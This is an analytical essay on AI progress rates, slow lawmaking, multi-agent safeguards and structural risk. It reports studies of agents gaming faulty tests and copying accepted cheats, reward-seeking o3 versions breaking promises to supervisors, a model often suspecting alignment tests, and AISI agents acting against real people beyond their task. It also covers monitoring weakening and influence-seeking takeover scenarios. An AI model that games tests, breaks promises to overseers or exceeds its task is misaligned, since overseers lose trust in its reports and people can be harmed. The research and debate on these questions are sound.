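METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated the new pace at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The pace had not slowed by November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is also tenfold a year, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The time horizons of the best public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025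 to as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

Forecasters have found this pace hard to judge. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, but the tasks changed, so the comparison is loose.

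The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in horizon can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AIs than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

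A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal AI use. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam's central estimates for real work were about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, so the extrapolation was 133 and 177 times as long. Naam's critics suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the internal tasks might have been impossible.

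METR's own results suggest the same conclusion as Naam's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful.

The extra time this would give institutions depends on whether real work lags the benchmark by a constant factor. If the factor stays at 133, which is about seven doublings, real work would be about two years behind at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam also argued that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly, and if that is right, the delay could be far longer.

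### How long institutions take

Suppose officials start drafting a rule for current AI, and it becomes enforceable *T* months later. If AI capability doubles every *d* months, it will have grown by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d* by then. That factor is two if the rule takes one doubling time to become enforceable, and about a thousand if it takes ten.

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties with fines and limits on market access, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The period from proposal to enforcement powers was just over 63 months, or about nine doublings at METR's original rate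 and between seventeen and eighteen at the latest one.

The table makes the same comparison for a standard, a treaty and an outside review of an AI company.

| Process | Time taken | Growth in time horizon if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of AI research at Anthropic, 2026 | 11 weeks | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| A typical international (ISO) standard | About 3 years | 35-fold | 1,000-fold |
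| Chemical Weapons Convention, from opening for signature (1993) to entry into force (1997) | 4 years, 3 months | 160-fold | 20,000-fold |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | 5 years, 3 months | 530-fold | 200,000-fold |

Neither rate held throughout the Act's history, so its true figure lies somewhere between the last two. On the same schedule, a law proposed in December 2026 would be enforced from March 2032. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every seven months, even the old rate would by then allow AIs to complete tasks of about 14,000 hours, or seven working years. At the current rate, the projected task length is too large to be informative.

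In some ways, slow lawmaking is a smaller problem than it appears. A duty to report accidents or admit inspectors may still make sense when AI is far more capable, although a rule that names a particular capability goes out of date quickly. Lawmakers can also change a proposal along the way, as they did when they added rules for general-purpose models that were missing from the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act. A law can also let a regulator update technical thresholds without going back to parliament, which removes some of the slowest steps.

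Even a quick review can come late, however. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's assessment of risks from automated research in models that existed on 15 July 2026. It was published on 5 November, nearly four months, or about one doubling, after that date. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

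### AI's share of AI research

If AI does more of the research that improves AI, the doubling time may get shorter. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

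On its own, a 26% share would make research only 1.35 times as fast at most, by Sotala and Yampolskiy's formula. A 90% share would raise the limit to ten times. But AI also helps with the work that people still lead, so the share could understate the present speed of research.

After METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, but only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found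 most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that AI must be speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power for training, so methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If output grows with the square root of each, and experiments do not speed up, labour has to increase by the square of that improvement, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimated about tenfold, with wide uncertainty, and noted that Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

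Cotra used this calculation to argue that superintelligence might be close, but it also shows a strong constraint on progress, because a tenfold increase in labour only doubles the overall pace. It is unclear how long this constraint will last. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR had observed no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

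Evidence from code is weaker. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) concluded from this that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed.

OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it said that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For now, people set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

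### Forecasts at the end of 2026

METR's assessment led several forecasters to expect faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather use it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human team without AI. Before the update, even the group member who expected the fastest progress gave such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

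The same group's record shows how quickly such judgements can change. Some of its members had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. By November they thought AI was speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

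Christiano, the leading gradualist, is now among those most worried about speed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause. This is consistent with his earlier view, since progress without jumps can still be very fast.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil was more sceptical in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month. Erdil saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence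 explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

Part of this gap arises because they were forecasting different things. AI could surpass experts at intellectual work some years before robots and factories automated the rest of the economy. But Erdil's doubts about an early explosion are a real disagreement with Lifland's group, and it matters a great deal for institutions. A law that took as long as the EU AI Act could be in force well before 2040. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, governments will have to rely mostly on existing laws and agencies.

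### Is a gradual but fast takeoff soft enough?

Sotala and Yampolskiy described a soft takeoff as one in which "time is not of the essence" and learning goes at a fairly human pace. Progress that doubles every few months does not fit that description, even if it is smooth. If the 2027 forecasts are even roughly right, the condition in premise 1 fails. Gradual progress is therefore not enough to make integration work, at least if integration means that courts, markets and regulators adapt as they go along.

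A later takeoff would help even if it were fast, because institutions could use the years beforehand to train inspectors, pass laws and agree on when developers must stop. Premise 1 is about adjustment during takeoff, so it hardly bears on this preparation. Gradual progress makes preparation easier because it produces evidence, such as METR's findings at Anthropic, while people still do most of the research.

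People can also change the speed of takeoff, which Premise 1 treats as fixed. Lifland and colleagues made their forecast conditional on no deliberate slowdown, such as the kind of pause Christiano wants. If governments could make developers stop for two years at a dangerous point, a takeoff that would have lasted one year would last three, and longer pauses could make it soft. But governments would need the legal powers and the means of detection before that point, and the pause would have to bind nearly every developer capable of continuing. Otherwise it would only give the lead to whichever company or country ignored it.

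## From one superintelligent agent to many AI systems that check one another

Premises 2 and 3 of the argument against relying on integration are that some AGIs may never adopt cooperative values, and that society could eventually police them only with AGIs that are already safe. Both problems are worse if advanced AI is a single agent far ahead of everything else. Since 2014, many researchers have come to expect a large number of systems instead, some of which might keep the others in check.

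### What form advanced AI would take

In the central scenario Bostrom described in 2014, nobody could stop a single goal-driven agent once it had a decisive strategic advantage, so the outcome depended on what its designers had done beforehand.

Some writers already disagreed. Francis Heylighen thought a stand-alone computer was very unlikely to become superintelligent because societies of minds always outperform individuals. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who reported his view, replied that the difference between an individual and a community might mean little for AGIs, since a million minds that can copy themselves and communicate perfectly may behave like parts of one mind. Hall argued that an AGI would do better to specialise and trade than to work on improving itself alone, though a community of trading AGIs might still improve quickly and leave humans behind.

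The engineer K. Eric Drexler offered the most developed alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that studies of superintelligence had based their picture of AI on an idealised model of human decision makers. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, starts from how people produce AI systems and what those systems do, which is mostly perform tasks. One service might translate documents, another design circuits and a third check the designs. Together, the services could do everything a superintelligence could, including the research that improves AI, without any one system having its own goals for the world. An EA Forum entry, *Comprehensive AI Services*, quotes Drexler's description of agents as "a class of service-providing products". Customers could buy agents, but progress would not depend on them.

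In Drexler's account, many people could stop a dangerous system. An operator could switch off a faulty service and buy another, and one service could check another's work. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post that followed several conversations with Drexler, called his ideas important but expressed scepticism about many of his conclusions.

One reason for doubt is that owners may not want their AI to remain a service. Sotala and Yampolskiy had made this point about question-answering oracles, citing automated trading and the US military. Trading programs decide within fractions of a second, so a firm that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't. The military planned to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where they give each order, to "on the loop", where they supervise and step in if something goes wrong. Owners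 have a reason to turn a service into an agent wherever speed matters and their opponents also use AI.

Later language models, which Drexler had not anticipated, fit neither picture well. They are general, like the AGI imagined in 2014, but several firms sell them, and customers use them for separate jobs. Customers also run them as agents that plan, use tools and act with little direction, often in teams whose members build on one another's work. The governance scholar Allan Dafoe calls the view of AI as many interacting systems an "ecology" perspective.

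When many AI systems are in use, the firm that hosts a model can withdraw it (unless others have already downloaded it), a customer can halt a job, and other AI systems can flag problems. But one model can serve as translator, designer and inspector at the same time, and a dozen services that look independent may be copies of the same system, with the same faults.

### Early proposals for mutual policing

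A multi-system safeguard is an arrangement in which several AI systems watch, limit or correct one another. Sotala and Yampolskiy described three early versions:

- **A mixed population.** Hall expected there to be a great variety of AGIs, and thought those with good morals would keep the unsafe ones in check.
- **A community of equals.** Goertzel and Pitt proposed building AGIs of roughly equal intelligence that would police one another. If one started to "go off the rails", the rest could stop it. No member would have to control a mind much more intelligent than its own.
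- **A chain of overseers.** Stuart Armstrong suggested that people could check an AGI slightly more intelligent than themselves, which could check one slightly more intelligent than itself, and so on up to a superintelligence.

Carl Shulman suggested that AIs could check whether countries comply with a treaty. A state might give an AI inspector full access to its secrets if the inspector could report nothing except violations.

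Armstrong acknowledged that communication might break down somewhere along the chain, or that an overseer might misjudge the more intelligent system above it. If each of ten overseers has an independent 95% chance of judging correctly, the chance that all ten do so is about 60%. The lowest AI also has to be trustworthy, and Sotala and Yampolskiy thought building it might be no easier than building a trustworthy superintelligence.

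They objected to mutual policing among equals for a different reason. A community of AGIs can restrain one member that goes wrong, but it offers no protection if most members have flawed programming or side with one another against people. Mutual policing therefore depends on safe design. They added that even a network a hundred times as intelligent as one made up only of humans might lose to a more sophisticated AGI.

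The objection is right that a community of hostile AGIs would not protect anyone, but AIs may not need to be safe in every respect to police one another. Someone who would cheat on their own taxes may still be a competent auditor of other people's. Similarly, an AI could be unreliable at doing a task but reliable at checking one. A multi-system safeguard needs enough members that recognise bad behaviour and act on it, which is a weaker requirement than nearly all of them having good values. Whether AI systems meet this requirement is an empirical question that researchers have begun to test in part.

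### Patchwork AGI and markets for agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a detailed case for planning around groups of agents. They proposed the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI.

Tomašev and colleagues gave the example of a financial report that no single agent can write. One agent takes the order and divides up the work. A second finds company filings and market news, a third extracts the figures from them, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. They expected such teams to spread because a top model is too expensive for most tasks, which creates demand for cheaper specialists. Common standards for communication also make it easier to combine agents from different makers.

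A patchwork AGI might arrive without anyone noticing, because there would be no single system to test. It could develop slowly, or suddenly after someone introduced a better way of assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggested watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

The hypothesis relied partly on the limits of individual models, most of which then had time horizons below three hours. Horizons have since grown far longer, which makes it more plausible that a single model will become an AGI before any patchwork does. The longer horizons affect the safety proposals less, because several AGIs that trade and work together would also need rules.

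Tomašev and colleagues proposed four layers of protection: the design of the market in which agents deal with one another, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market design borrows heavily from finance and commercial law:

- **Identity.** Every agent has an identifier that nobody can forge, tied to a legal owner who answers for what it does.
- **Bonds.** Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent deposits money. It loses the deposit if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
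- **AI judges.** A second AI compares finished work with the contract, and payment goes through only if the work passes.
- **Taxes on harm.** An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. It would therefore pay a high fee to add text that is 95% redundant and a low fee to add something new.
- **Circuit breakers.** If transactions suddenly multiply or one group starts to monopolise resources, the market slows those agents down. In an emergency it pauses all non-essential activity.

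The whole market would operate in a sandbox with controlled links to the outside world. This creates what Tomašev and colleagues called the leakage problem. The agents are valuable only if they can affect the real world, but every such link is also a possible way out. People could approve the most important actions, but a large market might produce far more of these than people could review.

Competition is another difficulty, because safety checks take time and money, and careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues wanted safety certificates that customers would pay extra for, but acknowledged that it is not always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

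They conceded most of Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection when they wrote that individual agents "must all be individually aligned". But they also argued that a group of agents may be easier to govern than one AGI, because overseers can record and regulate the messages between agents, while a single model's internal workings are hard to interpret. That is a real advantage over the 2014 picture, although it depends on the important decisions being visible in the messages. Part of the original problem also remains, because the AI judges themselves need protection from manipulation.

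Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, went further and argued for building institutions for agents rather than better aligning individual models. Ruan objects that the same agent often plans a task, carries it out and judges the result, and proposes a separation of powers instead. One branch sets the terms of a job, another does the work inside a restricted computing environment, and a third checks the output before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step, while a judicial body handles disputes.

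Ruan cited a simulated economy called La Serenissima as evidence that agents need such institutions. During crises, 31.4% of its agents became deceptive, although nothing explicitly rewarded deception. The deceptive agents accumulated wealth 234% faster than the honest ones. Ruan blamed the lack of any institution that could make deception unprofitable.

Ruan has worked through the design only on paper, for a financial settlement across several borders. Ruan's employer, the NetX Foundation, has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it is developing the platform, which has its own crypto token. A deeper problem is that separation of powers works among people partly because legislators and judges have different interests. If copies of one model run all three branches, the branches may be separate only formally.

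### How cheating spreads among agents

The largest experimental test of how agents influence one another came in November 2026. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reported 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running six commercial models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that every correct solution failed it. They were instructed not to tamper with tests or write code aimed at particular test cases, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported the fault, while a cheating agent made the test pass. In team conditions, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether an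 automatic check had accepted it.

The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
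| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The second row shows that agents began cheating without an example to copy. Vaid traced this mainly to the sentence about acceptance. Of the single agents that saw that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and didn't see it.

Vaid considered two explanations for the spread. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and they often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. A cheat may also show agents how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too. Both effects probably contribute, since changing only the label made a large difference but did not stop the copying.

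Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, 30% of the others were cheating after three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Cheating carried over to new tasks only in some conditions. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat started a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

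These results support part of Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection. A community of similar agents can spread a fault as easily as it can correct one, and agents that behave well alone may not behave well together. But two findings count against the objection.

Warnings often reduced cheating. When honest agents in the networks posted messages about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12% instead of reaching 30%. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Timing mattered, because 82% of warned agents still cheated if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

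The AI reviewer was also very accurate, approving only one of 172 cheats. It ran GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model that copied accepted cheats 94% of the time. This is direct evidence that a model can reliably catch cheating in other agents' work even if it often cheats in its own. The safeguard failed later because the rejected code stayed in the record, and a third of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected code would have stopped them, but recommended that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

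The experiments covered one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, but agents in the real world have behaved in similar ways. In 2026, bad behaviour seems to have spread among a swarm of agents through a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says there is no evidence so far that any of the agents tried to report or stop it. The Foundation suggests that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they may not have been typical. Vaid also cites a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents did report a cheat to the group but could not stop it from spreading, because no institution had the power to act on the report.

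### The values of current models

Premise 2, that some AGIs may never adopt cooperative values, is harder to test because a model can behave well for the wrong reason. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

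In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

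They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two rates grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

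Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The model's choices changed much less when the grader was not one of the two parties.

None of these versions of o3 had received safety training, and the findings apply only to the kinds of task the researchers tested. The results are evidence about what reinforcement learning does when nothing counteracts it, rather than about the models companies sell.

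Reward-seeking can both support and undermine multi-system safeguards. Bostrom's incentive methods and the bonds of Tomašev and colleagues require agents that respond to incentives, and an agent that cares about its grader will do so. But it has no reason to behave well when the grader is absent, mistaken or powerless. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can make agents chase a visible payoff, such as an account balance or a score, at the expense of the real task, and that they continue to do so in unfamiliar settings. In a market of such agents, a reputation score would strongly influence behaviour, but the agents would pursue the score rather than the trustworthiness it is meant to measure.

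Tests of a model's values are also becoming harder to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, much as in Bostrom's story of the AI in the sandbox. The finding does not mean that the model would have behaved worse if it had not suspected a test.

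AISI concluded that "Alignment is not solved" and that developers therefore need to oversee models while they are in use. It described using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical. Sotala and Yampolskiy had treated this proposal as a variant of safe design, and it has become normal practice partly because safe design is incomplete. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

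AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how its own agents in a cybersecurity test took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its evaluations after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring.

### Are current models easier to steer than people feared?

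Despite these failures, there is a good case that current models are easier to steer than many people expected in 2014. A major worry then was that nobody could state human values precisely enough for a machine. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave the example of an AGI that had to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible, and altered their brains so that their preferences were easy to satisfy. They reported that value learning, just one approach to the problem, might need economists, mathematicians and philosophers as well as AI researchers.

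Language models have reduced this problem. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing and usually understand what an instruction means without a formal definition. Developers can then train them on people's judgements of their answers, or on another model's judgements guided by written principles.

In Vaid's experiments, two short, plainly worded warnings almost eliminated cheating in small teams. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. An AI trying only to pass tests would have copied the cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

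Sotala and Yampolskiy could reply that they already expected sufficiently intelligent AGIs to understand human values. They also pointed out that humans often understand values they do not share. Similarly, the late version of o3 sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that it faced a conflict and broke its promise anyway. Better understanding removes one obstacle to safe design, but it doesn't ensure that a model has the right motives.

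In Vaid's experiments, the sensitivity to context that made warnings effective also made cheating spread after a single cheat was accepted. One accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, and not at all in Claude Opus 5.5. A team of models that police one another could use these differences by assigning the checking to the models that best resist bad examples. Vaid did not test mixed teams in which such a model could remove a cheat before the others saw it.

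## Structural risk and what it adds to accidents and misuse

A reliable safeguard helps only if its owners leave it on. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

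Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, used this crash to show what people miss when they divide AI risks into accidents and misuse. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways. Misuse is unethical use, such as faking a video for political purposes. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, which suggests remedies such as better engineering or punishing the culprit. They wanted analysts to look further back, at the incentives and circumstances under which people make decisions. Social scientists call these "structure".

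Structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives and environments, or from how these shape decisions about AI. It can exist even when nobody misuses an AI system and no system malfunctions.

### The two directions and the test

AI creates structural risk when it pressures decision-makers into harmful or risky choices, even if they are competent and mean well. For example, it might make defensive preparations look like an attack, or make a competition seem winner-take-all.

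Structure affects AI when existing pressures lead people to build or use it dangerously, as at Uber. In a military example, Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Two countries could sincerely hold this position and still adopt the weapons because each suspected the other of doing so.

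Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether a risk would change if one agent behaved differently. If it would stay about the same, it has a structural cause. They compare such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow off.

Suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 65%. If one company becomes perfectly safe, the chance falls only to 61%, but if all ten halve their own risk, it falls to 40%. Competition could further reduce the benefit of one company's caution, because customers might move to its rivals.

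The railways before the First World War pass the test fairly clearly. On one prominent account of the war's origins, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. A more patient minister in one country could not have changed the timetables in the others. Historians still debate how much the railways contributed to the war.

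Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. AI could one day undermine this by helping a rival find missiles and submarines that used to be well hidden. A state that fears losing its weapons has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its leader is calm and only wants to defend it. A resulting war might not involve any AI systems, although AI would have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this as an illustration and left open how plausible it was.

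The Uber crash is a less clear case. If the engineers had left the brake on, the pedestrian would probably have lived. But the pressure on them would have remained, and so would some of the risk of a similar crash at Uber or a competitor. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is about the level of risk, so the crash still counts as partly structural.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies a similar test, but to harms. Under this test, a harm is structural if it arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. By that definition, the Uber crash was hardly structural.

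An incident from 2026 shows why this difference matters. Agents in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test acted against real people. This looked like an accident because their operators had not intended it, and the institute could respond as it would to an accident, by tightening its own tests.

Anyone who tests AI for dangerous abilities has a reason to make the tests realistic, which can mean giving agents real tools and connections. They also have a reason to work fast, because new models keep arriving. Precautions at one institute do not remove those pressures elsewhere. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) supports this reading in general terms, using three historical disasters to argue that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice.

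Which reading is right depends on the risk in question. This institute largely controlled the risk from its own tests, but the risk from all such tests, across governments and companies, may be structural. Finding out would require evidence of whether other testers had taken the same shortcuts for the same reasons, which a comparison with older disasters cannot provide.

### From structural causes to collective remedies

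Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that many AI risks require collective action. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Some serious AI risks arise because incentives lead competent, well-meaning people to act dangerously.
2. Changing the behaviour of one person or organisation leaves such a risk about the same.
3. Reducing the risk therefore requires many of them to change their behaviour together.
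4. Competitors will do this only under shared norms or institutions, such as regulators, courts and treaties.

If all four are true, nobody can greatly reduce these risks without shared norms or institutions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called acting on structure "often the most, and sometimes the only, effective policy direction".

The case for building such institutions also assumes that they can change the structure without unacceptable downsides. People may understand exactly why a structure is dangerous and still be unable to change it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that a new norm needs a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring them and the political means to punish violations. Even then, the norm may fail. They thought the biggest obstacle within a country was usually that regulators lacked money and expertise, while between countries there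 is no authority that can impose a solution.

As evidence that this can be done, they cited the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences that might have unsettled nuclear deterrence. These examples show that rivals can sometimes change a dangerous structure together, but the missile treaty lasted only until the United States withdrew in 2002. Neither treaty required states to restrain a technology that could soon transform their whole economies. An agreement on AI could also do more harm. A weak one might hold back only the careful countries, while an enforcer strong enough to bind everyone could itself become a danger.

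Premise 3 also has an exception, because one actor can sometimes change the structure alone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed the trade-off between safety and performance among the structural features that matter. A developer who discovered and published a safety method that sacrificed little performance would improve that trade-off for every competitor. DeepMind similarly notes that much of its technical work will also be relevant to structural risks. Technical work may therefore partly remedy a risk with structural causes.

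### Stories of failure without a single culprit

Several writers have described how such pressures could end in catastrophe. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano told a two-part story and rejected the usual picture of a malicious AI that suddenly overpowers everyone.

The first part starts from the fact that trial and error works best for goals people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work, but helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder to test. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search an enormous number of strategies for ones that improve whatever people measure. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might at first prevent crime, but later find it easier to suppress complaints and hide its failures.

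In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people would correct the measures for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to understand. Many would feel that something had gone wrong, but they would also be getting richer, and experts would disagree about whether things were going badly. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

In the second part, training produces AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would score well in training because scoring well helps it gain influence, so developers could not easily tell it from one with the intended goals. Christiano did not know how often this would happen. The influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack left society too weak to recover from many automated systems failing together. If people had handled the earlier,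 small failures well, there might be no medium-sized failures to warn them.

Critch (2021) moved the emphasis from AI systems to processes. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* defines a RAAP as a process that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. One of its examples is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Persuading everyone to go somewhere else may be easier than persuading one person to stay behind.

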